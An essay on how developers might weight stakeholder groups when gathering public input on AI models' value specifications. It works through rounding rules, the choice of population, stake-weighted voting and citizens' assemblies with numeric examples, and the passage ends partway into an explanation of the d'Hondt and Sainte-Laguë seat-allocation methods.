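# Apportionment methods for weighting stakeholder groups when specifying the values of AI models

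## What is divided when groups help set a model's values

Apportionment is the division of a fixed number of indivisible things, most often seats in a legislature, among groups according to their size. Exact shares are rarely whole numbers. A province with enough people for 2.4 seats has to receive two or three, and any rounding rule will favor some groups over others. Politicians and mathematicians have argued over such rules since the first United States census in 1790. The same arithmetic applies wherever several populations share a decision and someone has to decide how much each one counts.

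Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) train them to refuse certain requests, to state or withhold opinions on politics, and to be blunt or gentle with a person in distress. People disagree about how models should behave in these cases, often along lines of nationality, religion or politics, and some developers have begun to ask members of the public what they want. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue for asking the public, partly by citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. But when groups differ in size, whether people think "one person, one vote" or "one group, one vote" gives an arbitrary advantage tends to depend on which group they belong to.

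The groups divide influence over a value specification, which is a written document or a body of training judgments that sets how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. A body of training judgments consists of many thousands of records in which someone read two or more answers to the same question and marked the best one, without anyone having to write down the underlying rule. A stakeholder group is a population whose members count together when the developer allocates influence, such as the residents of a country or the adherents of a religion.

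### Three points of entry

The most familiar way to give groups influence is a panel that deliberates or votes on a value specification, with seats divided among the groups. A group's influence is then roughly its number of seats.

Groups can also influence a model's values through the choice of principles for a document. The public proposes or votes on principles, and some procedure selects which ones to include. In a training method called Constitutional AI, written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" then guide the choice between pairs of candidate answers. A group does well if the final list contains principles its members support. Repeating an idea can also give it more weight. The word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written by 2023. When Huang and colleagues built a version from public input, they merged near-duplicates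 by hand so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it.

The third way groups can influence a model's values is through raters, people whose comparisons of model answers serve as training data. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model towards the answers that raters prefer. If a developer recruits most of its raters from one country, that country's preferences dominate the data without anyone having decided that they should. The developer can correct this by recruiting a different mix of raters or by giving some comparisons more weight during training.

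Panel seats, principles and rater weights call for different mathematics. Each panel seat is whole and belongs to one group, so the problem is how to round each group's share. A principle is also whole, but several groups can support the same one, so it makes little sense to assign a rule against deception, for example, to only one of them. Rater weights need almost no rounding, since a developer can give a group 2.4 percent of the total weight, or 2.417 percent, but the developer still has to decide what the percentage should be.

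### What developers do now

The best-documented attempt to write a specification from public input is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI. The organisation explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it chose Anthropic's method because the public could steer written principles directly. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, who used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and required each person to cast 30 votes before proposing a statement.

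Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per person; the published average of 34 matches the number of votes per statement. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and off-topic suggestions, which left 275 statements. They used the best-supported of these to put together a constitution with 75 principles, by the count in a comparison published by Anthropic (2023). The company's existing list had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

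Huang and colleagues assigned no weights to demographic groups, but several of their decisions had a similar effect. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, and each participant's vote counted once, so a region's influence roughly followed its population. The team left race out because the survey company's tools did not cover it. It also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without the filter had produced poor data. The team judged the resulting bias tolerable, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. On that figure, the filter could have left about two in five adults with no influence on the result.

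The researchers applied another weight later, when they selected statements. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. (The paper gives 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the sample, so the ratio is a better guide than the counts.) The researchers ranked statements by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, which made the smaller group count as much as the larger. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That description fits how participants were sampled better than how statements were selected, since a statement that everyone in the larger group supported would still have failed if everyone in the smaller group had rejected it.

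The public's principles affected the model to some extent. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and one written by Anthropic. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard benchmark. But on a test that compares a model's answers with US opinion surveys, the public model matched every political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. The researchers attributed this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion. Including a group's principles in a constitution can therefore produce a model whose answers match that group's opinions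 less closely.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise involved a similar number of people but had a different design. After pilot studies with around 1,000 individuals, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 participants for the main round, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). They lived in 19 countries, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained the rankings, without reading the whole Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec as written. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

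These rankings resemble raters' judgments, but OpenAI used them to look for changes to the text. Researchers drafted some proposals and a reasoning model drafted others. Internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside, weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not show. The company did not take the final wording back to the participants. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt proposals that affect rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Users and developers cannot override the rules at the top, so the public has the least say over the rules that people are also least able to change for themselves.

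About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges selection bias in the pool but does not present the American share as one that anyone had argued for. A company could reasonably set shares by counting its users, and Americans may make up a larger part of ChatGPT's users than of humanity. That might justify the American share, but OpenAI would have to state that it was using this rule.

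In both exercises, the company kept control of the writing. Anthropic's present constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), lists as its authors and contributors Askell, Carlsmith, three other Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many others. The authors also thank colleagues and external reviewers for their comments, and they call the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Authorship is more widely shared at OpenAI. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, that dozens have written parts of it, and that a group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approves the final version. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. In that update, the company described its role as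 writing the Spec and setting the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also invited the public to say where they disagreed with the new balance.

Both companies still consult. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with clergy and academics from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests for, and it plans to consult legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. One participant told Scientific American that everyone at the meeting was keen to listen, but there was also "a question of what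 do we do with this information".

The companies' accounts of these consultations describe who took part, sometimes in detail, but include no weight for any group and no rule for setting one. They leave open how much a Sikh scholar's view should count relative to a Greek Orthodox one, or a Kenyan's ranking relative to an American's.

I think the weights given to each group matter little for most statements, because people mostly agree on them, but determine the answer on the divisive statements that cause trouble. If every group wants the model to be honest, any division of influence yields an honest model. Huang and colleagues measured how divided their participants were on each statement, on a scale from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a gap of 75 percentage points between those who agreed and those who disagreed. OpenAI chose to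 work on preferences that its participants shared, and still lists among the limits of its study the cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Five groups and twenty seats

Suppose a developer wants a panel of 20 people to vote on changes to its value specification, and has decided to allocate the seats by population. The affected population falls into five groups, A to E, with 53, 25, 12, 7 and 3 percent of the people.

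A group's entitlement is the fraction of total influence it can claim before rounding, so A's is 0.53 and E's is 0.03. The exact seat share is the entitlement times the number of seats. The last two columns of the table below show the result of rounding each share to the nearest whole number. Here the rounded shares happen to add up to exactly 20 seats.

| Group | Percent of population | Exact seat share | Seats after rounding to nearest | Difference |
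|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 10.6 | 11 | +0.4 |
| B | 25 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 2.4 | 2 | −0.4 |
| D | 7 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| E | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |

Only B can get exactly its due share. Rounding up gives A and E an extra 0.4 of a seat each, which increases A's share by about 4 percent and E's by 67 percent. If E's share had been rounded down, E would have had no seat.

Rounding matters less in a larger body. In a sample of 1,002 people, like the one Anthropic used, E would be due 30.06 places, and losing the fraction would barely reduce its share. Rounding becomes serious when the panel is small enough for its members to talk to each other, which is also when a panel has the most to offer over a survey.

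### Size bias and manipulation

Size bias is the average difference between the seats a method gives a group and the group's exact seat share, taken over many possible populations because a single case shows very little. In the table, E gets more than its exact share, but with 2 percent of the population its exact share would have been 0.4 and the same rounding would have given it no seats. A method has a size bias when groups of a given size consistently get more than their exact share, or consistently get less. For example, a rule could round every group down, which fills 18 of the 20 seats, and give the remaining two to the largest group. A would then have 12 seats, 1.4 more than its exact share. Under this rule, the largest group would never get less than its exact share, whatever the population.

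The measure takes entitlements as given. If the developer has counted the wrong people, or based entitlements on population when it should have used something else, even a method with no size bias will reproduce the mistake.

Manipulation is a separate worry. In one kind, a group or someone acting for it may change the groups or their counts, for example by splitting the group in two, merging it with a neighbour or overstating its membership. Religious consultation shows that the same problem can arise without bad faith. According to Scientific American, the traditions at one of Anthropic's meetings included Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. If every tradition on such a list had one seat, a religion listed as several churches would hold more seats than a religion of the same size listed under a single name.

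The other kind of manipulation is misreporting preferences. A panel member whose favourite among three drafts has no chance of winning may do better to vote for their second choice. A participant on a platform like Polis may mark "disagree" on a statement they merely find uninteresting, to help a rival statement rise in the ranking. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. In Collective Constitutional AI, the two kinds of manipulation would have been hard to separate, because the software derived the opinion groups from the votes, so someone who voted insincerely could also have changed which group they belonged to.

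A method can do well on size bias and badly on manipulation because size bias is averaged over many populations, while manipulation concerns a single case. Rounding to the nearest whole number has little size bias, at least among groups due a seat or more, since the leftover fraction is above one half about as often as below it. But a group that knows the numbers can exploit the rounding in its own case. D, with an exact share of 1.4, gets one seat. If D presents itself as two groups of 3.5 percent, each has an exact share of 0.7 and rounds up to one seat. The panel now has 21 seats, one too many. The usual remedy is to shrink all the shares by the same small proportion until the total is right. A loses a seat first, because its 10.6 needs only to fall below 10.5. D ends up with two seats and A with ten, although neither's population has changed.

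A rule can also prevent one kind of manipulation but allocate seats disproportionately. If each of the five groups gets four seats regardless of size, no group can gain by inflating its membership. But the size bias is enormous: A falls 6.6 seats short of its exact share and E has 3.4 too many. Groups also gain more by splitting than under the other rule. Neither rule affects whether the panel's members vote sincerely, which depends on the voting rule they use.

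## Deciding which groups count and what share each is owed

A developer who divides 20 panel seats among five groups by population has already decided that these five groups should have a say and that each group's share should depend on its headcount. Either decision can shift far more seats than the choice of rounding rule can.

These decisions are easy to miss when the stated aim is for AI to follow the values of "society". Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a designer to find. The designer has to decide whose views to include, how to identify those views and how to combine them. Baum calls the first decision "standing".

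### Choosing the population

Users are the easiest people for a developer to ask, because the company can question them inside the product. They are also directly affected by the model's answers. Landemore (2026), a political theorist at Yale, reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But a billion people is only about one in eight of humanity, and surveying users leaves out anyone who avoids a product because they dislike how it behaves.

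A developer could instead ask the citizens of one country, as Anthropic did when it recruited American adults in 2023. A country has a census to sample from, and courts and a legislature that can hold the company to account. The problem is that companies sell the same model abroad.

Many political theorists would start from the people a decision affects. Under the All Affected Principle, as stated in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020), a person gets a say on a decision if and only if it affects their interests. This includes people who never use a chatbot, such as job applicants whose CVs a model screens. The principle is also hard to apply. Angell and Huseby point out that versions of it differ on which interests count, and on whether a decision must actually affect someone, probably affect them, or only possibly affect them. If a possible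 effect is enough, a widely used model affects nearly everyone, and the population becomes humanity. Its size is known, but a good part of it is expensive to reach.

The right population may also depend on what the model is for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the goal of aligning one powerful system with the combined preferences of humanity. It proposes many systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the relevant stakeholders have negotiated. For a tutoring model in Kenyan schools, those stakeholders would mainly be Kenyan pupils, parents and teachers. This approach helps less with a general-purpose assistant, whose role covers most of what people do with language.

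Researchers who collect public feedback run into the same difficulty. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a workshop on the subject in August 2026. The write-up, *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), distinguishes three publics that researchers have in mind. The first is users, studied through forum posts or transcripts of real conversations, which show what people do unprompted but not why they did it or what came of it. The second is recruited study participants or poll respondents, who can answer detailed questions. Typical academic studies pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the people at the workshop were unsure how that affects who takes part. The third is anyone who wants to report something, a group that presumably leans towards people with a grievance and spare time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment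 Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed building evaluations of released models on such reports.

These publics disagree. One speaker at the workshop showed poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that consults its users will hear from people who are more positive about AI than Americans overall. Dai does not define the public, and asks political philosophers reading the piece to get in touch.

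The choice of whom to count can greatly change the groups' shares. Suppose the five groups in the earlier example are regions of the world, and 10 percent of people in A use the model, along with 40 percent in B, 50 percent in C, 20 percent in D and 60 percent in E. Among users, B is the largest group with 41 percent, while A falls from 53 percent to 22 percent, behind C. E, the smallest region, overtakes D. If the developer consulted only its home country, and that country was in B, the other four regions would get no seats.

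Anyone who controls the make-up of a population also has a way to control the result. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers actors who might change the make-up of society, "such as through fertility policy or genocide". A company can change its user base much more easily, by raising a price or withdrawing from a country.

### Choosing the dividing line

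After defining a population, the developer has to divide it into groups. International projects usually group people by nationality, because governments publish population counts and most people have exactly one nationality. Demographic categories such as age, gender and income suit survey companies' tools. Grouping by profession can identify people with relevant knowledge, such as doctors for rules on medical advice. Software can also group people by how they voted, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

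How a population is divided into groups matters only if opinion differs between them. For example, a proposed rule might let the model criticise religious leaders by name, with support from 30 percent of people in region A, 60 percent in B, 70 in C, 80 in D and 90 in E. Across the whole population, support is 47.6 percent. If men and women support the rule at the same rate, that figure stays the same whether a developer gives women a tenth of the influence or nine tenths. Support does differ between regions, so the weights given to them decide whether the rule passes.

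That is an argument for defining groups directly by opinion, since opinion groups follow the disagreement the developer needs to settle. They can also reveal a minority that no census category would identify. But an opinion group exists only after people have voted, so nobody can set its share in advance, and the number of groups depends partly on the software's settings. An opinion group's members also do not know they belong to it, and no one could speak for them. When Anthropic's researchers made the smaller opinion group count as much as the larger, they gave extra weight to several hundred people who probably did not know each other.

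The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a related objection, that much of the research on AI and democracy focuses too heavily on randomly selected groups that meet, deliberate and disband. It recommends attention to "enduring democratic publics" and how they shape collective behaviour. A developer following this advice would favour groups that exist outside the consultation, such as churches, unions and nations, which can notice and complain when a company ignores them. But the leaders of these groups may not want the same things as their members.

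### Equal, proportional and degressive shares

Once the groups are settled, the developer still has to decide what share of influence each is owed. The table shows exact seat shares on the 20-seat panel under four apportionment rules. The bottom row shows how much of the panel would support the rule on religious leaders if each group's members split the same way as their region.

| Group | Everyone, by headcount | Users, by headcount | One seat each, the rest by headcount | Equal shares |
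|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.60 | 4.33 | 8.95 | 4 |
| B | 5.00 | 8.16 | 4.75 | 4 |
| C | 2.40 | 4.90 | 2.80 | 4 |
| D | 1.40 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 4 |
| E | 0.60 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 4 |
| Support | 47.6% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 66.0% |

The rule fails in the first column and passes in the other three, although nobody has changed their mind.

Equal shares make most sense when the groups themselves have a claim to be heard. The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote because it treats states as equals, whatever their size. A developer that consults religious traditions may reasonably think that it needs to understand each one, and that a tradition with ten times the followers does not take ten times as long to explain. Equal shares also avoid arguments about membership figures, which for religions can be badly out of date. The drawback is that a person in E has nearly 18 times the influence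 of a person in A, and C, D and E together hold 12 of the 20 seats with 22 percent of the people. The allocation also depends on who wrote the list of groups.

The case for weighting groups by headcount rests on the equality of persons. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote of the moral judgment that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth", and *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* cites him in support of giving each individual's opinion equal weight. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a political authority is legitimate only if its procedures are fair, and that fairness entails an equal distribution of political power. Headcount also has a practical merit, which is that before rounding, each person has the same weight however the developer groups people. Support for the rule on religious leaders is therefore 47.6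 percent whether the groups are based on region, age or blood type.

The effect of headcount on small groups depends on how the panel decides. If A's members hold 11 of 20 seats and vote together, they win every majority vote, and the 47 percent of people who live elsewhere have no influence on the result. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, a defence of institutions such as federalism, Abizadeh argues that majority rule can conflict with political equality for this reason. Members of a persistent minority, a group that is outvoted again and again, can have equal votes without having equal power. Abizadeh argues that the usual view of power cannot explain this inequality because it overlooks the power of numbers.

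This seems to be the best argument for degressive shares, under which larger groups get at least as many seats as smaller ones but fewer per person. The European Parliament divides its seats among countries this way. Degressive shares also suit a panel that deliberates, because a group needs a seat to explain its views, and one that already has ten gains little from an eleventh. A separate argument, about how often a representative's vote changes the outcome, supports shares that grow with the square root of population.

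Degressive shares depend on a number that nobody knows how to justify. In the third column, each group gets one seat before the other 15 are divided by population. A person in E then has nearly three times the influence of a person in A, and the rule on religious leaders passes with 52.2 percent. If each group had been guaranteed half a seat's worth instead, support would have been 49.9 percent. Fairness to small groups does not determine which guarantee is right, and a developer that picks the figure after seeing the votes is choosing the outcome. A group can also gain influence under degressive shares by presenting itself as two.

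A developer could avoid assigning shares by requiring all groups to agree. Tan and colleagues prefer approaches based on agreement to adding up preferences, partly because adding up overlooks how contested values are. If every group must accept a standard, a small group has as much power to block it as a large one. This strongly protects small groups, but it also favours whatever standard is already in force and makes being on the list of groups even more valuable.

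### Power in proportion to stakes

None of these rules accounts for how much a decision matters to the people it affects. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests, so strong feelings alone don't give them one.

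Brighouse and Fleurbaey support the principle with three arguments. The first is that equal respect, which people usually cite in favour of equal votes, justifies equal power when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes subject the people with most to lose to the will of people who hardly care. The second is that people have more control over their own lives if they have more say in what affects them most. This is why a town runs its own parks, and why nobody else gets a vote on where you live.

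The third argument is a theorem about majority voting. Suppose a rule would take one unit of well-being from each of 60 people and give three units to each of 40 others. A simple majority rejects it. If each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose, the rule passes by 120 to 60, and total well-being rises by 60. In general, person *i* has the weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))| in a choice between options *x* and *y*, where Iᵢ(x) measures how well option *x* serves the person's interests and f is a function that can give more weight to improvements for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of f(I) always wins, because the margin in weighted votes equals the difference between the two totals. These totals put the options in a single order, so weighted majorities cannot prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*,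 as simple majorities can.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who could measure stakes this well would still need a vote to find the best option, because the size of people's stakes does not show which option they prefer. A developer may know that a clause on end-of-life questions matters a great deal to people with terminal illnesses without knowing whether they want the model to be franker or more guarded.

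Measuring the size of stakes is still hard. The weights must be recalculated for each pair of options, and doing so requires comparing different people's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure interests using a theory of social justice, which a developer would then have to choose. They recommend the principle as a general guideline and do not claim to offer a ready-to-use method.

Groups can also easily claim high stakes. Suppose the panel is considering how the model should discuss a religion whose followers mostly live in region D, and the developer accepts that each person there has ten times the stake of a person elsewhere. D's share rises from 7 percent to 43 percent. If D's representatives persuade the developer that the right figure is twenty, it rises to 60 percent, a majority. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, weighted majority voting is no easier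 to manipulate than ordinary majority voting. Anyone who wants to manipulate the result will therefore do it earlier, while the developer is still setting the weights.

Angell and Huseby accept the principle but want a person's weight on each decision to depend only on how much that decision affects them, with no adjustment for social justice. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who mildly oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail, and everyone loses the decision that matters most to them.

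They also consider the worry that the rich would gain votes, since people with more property have more at stake in a decision. They answer that other people have interests that do not depend on property, such as a clean environment or a traditional way of life, and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. They concede that some rich individuals would still have more influence than some poor ones. In value specification, the equivalent worry is about large business customers, who could truthfully say that a change in the model's behaviour would cost them millions.

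Angell and Huseby reject Goodin and Tanasoca's rival proposal, which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. The proposal may suit a developer better than a state. Someone who puts most of their power into the clause on religion has little left for the clause on medical advice. This discourages people from overstating their stakes, and the developer does not have to measure them. The drawback is that a person affected by many clauses gets no more total power than a person affected by hardly any.

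When a specification covers hundreds of topics, people's total stakes may be similar enough that weighting groups by headcount is a fair approximation of weighting them by stake. The case for stake weighting is stronger for single clauses that mainly affect one group, such as rules on how to talk to someone in a mental health crisis. Some of the people with the largest stakes cannot take part. Anthropic's 2023 sample included only adults, though children also use chatbots. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that trustees exercise the share of power owed to people who cannot represent themselves. They do not think parents should automatically get extra votes, and would leave children's long-term political interests, like those of future generations, to the electorate as a whole.

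### Experts and institutions

Developers consult professionals and organisations as well as populations, and headcount is little use for weighting professional groups or organisations. There are far fewer AI safety researchers than nurses, but their relative numbers are irrelevant to how much either group should influence a rule on dangerous chemistry.

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose an explicit scheme for weighting seven groups: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. (The main text lists international partners in place of regulators.) Each group proposes weights for various kinds of risk, and a formula determines how much each group's proposal counts. The scheme was designed to score how badly an AI incident harms democracy, so it would apply to value specification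 only by analogy, but both tasks involve weighting unlike groups.

The formula first gives group *k* a score:

u = α · log p + β · expertise + γ · impact

The first term reflects how well the group's view fits a statistical model of past incidents, and its multiplier, α, is 1 for every group. The multiplier on expertise, β, ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and the multiplier on impact, γ, ranges from 0.8 to 2.0 and is highest for affected communities. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

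Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not derive these ranges from anything. They also give no scale for expertise or impact, and the choice of scale can greatly change the groups' relative weights. Suppose affected communities have multipliers of 0.5 for expertise and 2.0 for impact, technical experts have 1.5 and 0.8, and the first term is the same for both. If both groups rate 1 for expertise and 1 for impact, their scores apart from the first term are 2.5 and 2.3, and affected communities count 1.2 times as much as the experts. If the developer instead rated both groups 10 out of 10 on each, the same multipliers would give scores of 25 and 23, and affected communities would count 7.4 times as much.

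Sahoo and Chhawacharia defend the scheme by arguing that any risk assessment contains political choices, and that writing the weights down makes them "explicit and contestable". This is an advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations, which publish no weights. But the paper doesn't explain how it derived its range of 0.8 to 2.0, so critics have no reasoning to dispute. Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to validate the weighting against past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That could show whether the scores would have flagged an incident, but not how much influence regulators deserve.

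Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise should not earn voting power. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, since technical knowledge gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should have influence by persuading the people who vote. They allow an exception for decisions in which everyone has the same interests and differs only in what they know. On this view, the impact term in *The Last Vote* is justified, but the expertise term mostly is not. Chemists should perhaps decide whether a given answer would help someone make a nerve agent, but a wider group should decide whether the model should refuse to help a novelist describe one.

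The seven weights may have the least influence on the groups' most serious disagreements. If the groups' proposals diverge too far, Sahoo and Chhawacharia call for rounds of deliberation and a check on whether different weights would change the result. If the conflict persists, the most protective assessment from directly affected communities prevails. These communities therefore decide the hardest cases, so it matters a great deal who represents them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list "unclear methodologies for identifying and legitimizing community representatives" among the paper's limitations, and acknowledge that the weighting may overlook strategic manipulation.

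### People who belong to several groups

So far each person has belonged to exactly one group. In practice a woman in region B may also be a nurse, a Muslim and under 35, and she may want the panel to reflect any of these. If the developer gives separate seats to regions, religions and professions, some people will count three times and others once.

Citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly selected members of the public to deliberate on a policy, usually handle this with quotas. Simple random selection among volunteers works poorly because some kinds of people volunteer more than others. The organisers choose several attributes, such as gender and region, and set a number of places for each value. A 20-seat panel might need ten women and ten men, and eleven people from region A, five from B, two from C and one each from D and E. Each member counts towards one gender quota and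 one region quota. An algorithm then searches the volunteers for panels that meet all the quotas and draws one at random, while keeping individual volunteers' chances of selection as fair as possible.

Quotas of this kind control each attribute separately, not their combinations. A panel could meet every quota above with ten women from A, one man from A and nine men from the other regions, leaving no women from B, C, D or E. Quotas on combinations would prevent this, but they soon outnumber the seats. Two genders, five regions, four age bands and three levels of education make 120 combinations. Organisers have to pick a few attributes and hope that the others turn out reasonably representative. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Assemblies*, observe that this choice is sometimes controversial and creates opportunities for manipulation.

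One proposal is to let people choose their own groups. Anyone could join one or more basic assemblies, which might represent a town, an ethnic group or an issue such as climate change. Assemblies that want to decide something together form a parent assembly and fill it with their own members. Parent assemblies can combine in the same way, so city assemblies might form a national one and national assemblies a global one.

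Each child assembly is due seats in the parent in proportion to its population. A person who belongs to several children is divided equally among them, so someone in three child assemblies adds one third to the population of each. In the running example, suppose that people making up 4 percent of the whole population live in B but also join D. Half of their weight moves to D, so B falls from 25 percent to 23 and D rises from 7 percent to 9. On a 20-seat panel, D's exact share rises from 1.4 seats to 1.8, and the total is still 20. If these people were counted fully in both groups, the percentages would add up to 104.

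Halpern and colleagues also want every person in the parent's population to have the same chance of a seat. They show that a simple lottery can achieve this. The lottery puts everyone in one random order, and every assembly takes the highest-ranked of its own people. Each child then gets at least its due share on average, but a group can still get less than its share in the actual draw. If organisers pick 50 people at random from ten districts of equal size, the chance that some district gets nobody is more than 5 percent, although each is due five seats.

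A stronger guarantee is that no child assembly ever gets fewer seats than its exact share rounded down. When the assemblies form a simple hierarchy and each person belongs to one basic assembly, an algorithm by Halpern and colleagues guarantees both this and equal chances for individuals. It assigns the fractional seats by lottery. D, with an exact share of 1.4, always gets one seat and has a 40 percent chance of a second, while E, with 0.6, has a 60 percent chance of one seat. The problem is much harder when memberships overlap, but their experiments suggest that both guarantees can usually be met at once even then.

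### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore proposes a two-stage consultation ending in a global citizens' assembly. The plan extends an earlier call by Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. In the first stage, which would take months, AI companies would use their own products to ask people around the world what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft constitution, and the results could be published by region to keep real disagreements visible. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with each other online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referenda where possible, and would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

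The population consulted changes between stages. The first stage reaches mostly people who already use AI, and Landemore accepts that a document from a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She argues in its defence that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a fair point, but the correction often took more than a century, and the people left out had to fight for it. The plan's later stages are meant to correct the exclusion much sooner, if there is time for them.

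*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI is among those campaigning for something similar. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance.

Representing "humanity's diversity" could mean allocating seats in proportion to population or including every nationality. In a proportional assembly of 100 people, each seat would represent roughly 82 million people. India and China would have about 17 seats each, while France and Britain could each expect less than one. Rounding down, as in the guarantee for nested assemblies, would leave all but about twenty countries with no assured seat. Including every nationality would take more than 100 seats, since the United Nations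 has 193 member states, and giving each state one seat would give Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people the same voice as India's 1.4 billion. Organisers could instead group countries into regions, but they would then have to decide, for example, whether Turkey belongs with Europe or the Middle East.

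## Turning shares into whole seats: d'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and their relatives

Suppose the developer has chosen the five regions and shares by headcount. A is due 10.6 of the panel's 20 seats, B 5, C 2.4, D 1.4 and E 0.6, and these have to become whole numbers. Parliaments use a handful of methods to do this. Germany rounds to the nearest whole number, the Czech Republic rounds down and Bulgaria uses largest remainders, according to Pukelsheim's *Proportional Representation* (2016). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described seating a panel by any of these methods, so the evidence about them comes from proofs, simulations and elections.

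### Finding a common divisor

With 20 seats, each seat should stand for 5 percent of the population. Dividing each group's percentage by 5 gives its exact seat share. Rounding these shares down gives 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, which fills only 18 of the 20 seats.

A divisor method fixes this by dividing each group's population by a chosen divisor, rounding the results, and adjusting the divisor until the rounded numbers add up to the number of seats (Kawane, Nagano and Izunaga, 2026, *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment*). Divisor methods differ only in how they round.

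The d'Hondt method rounds down, so the divisor has to fall to fill the two missing seats. At 4.3 the quotients are 12.33, 5.81, 2.79, 1.63 and 0.70, which round down to 12, 5, 2, 1 and 0. Both extra seats go to A. Cutting the divisor from 5 to 4.3 raises every quotient by about 16 percent, which adds 1.7 to A's quotient but only 0.1 to E's. A's quotient passes two whole numbers, and no other group's quotient reaches its next one.

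The Sainte-Laguë method rounds each quotient to the nearest whole number. Here a divisor of 5 works at the first attempt and gives 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1 seats.

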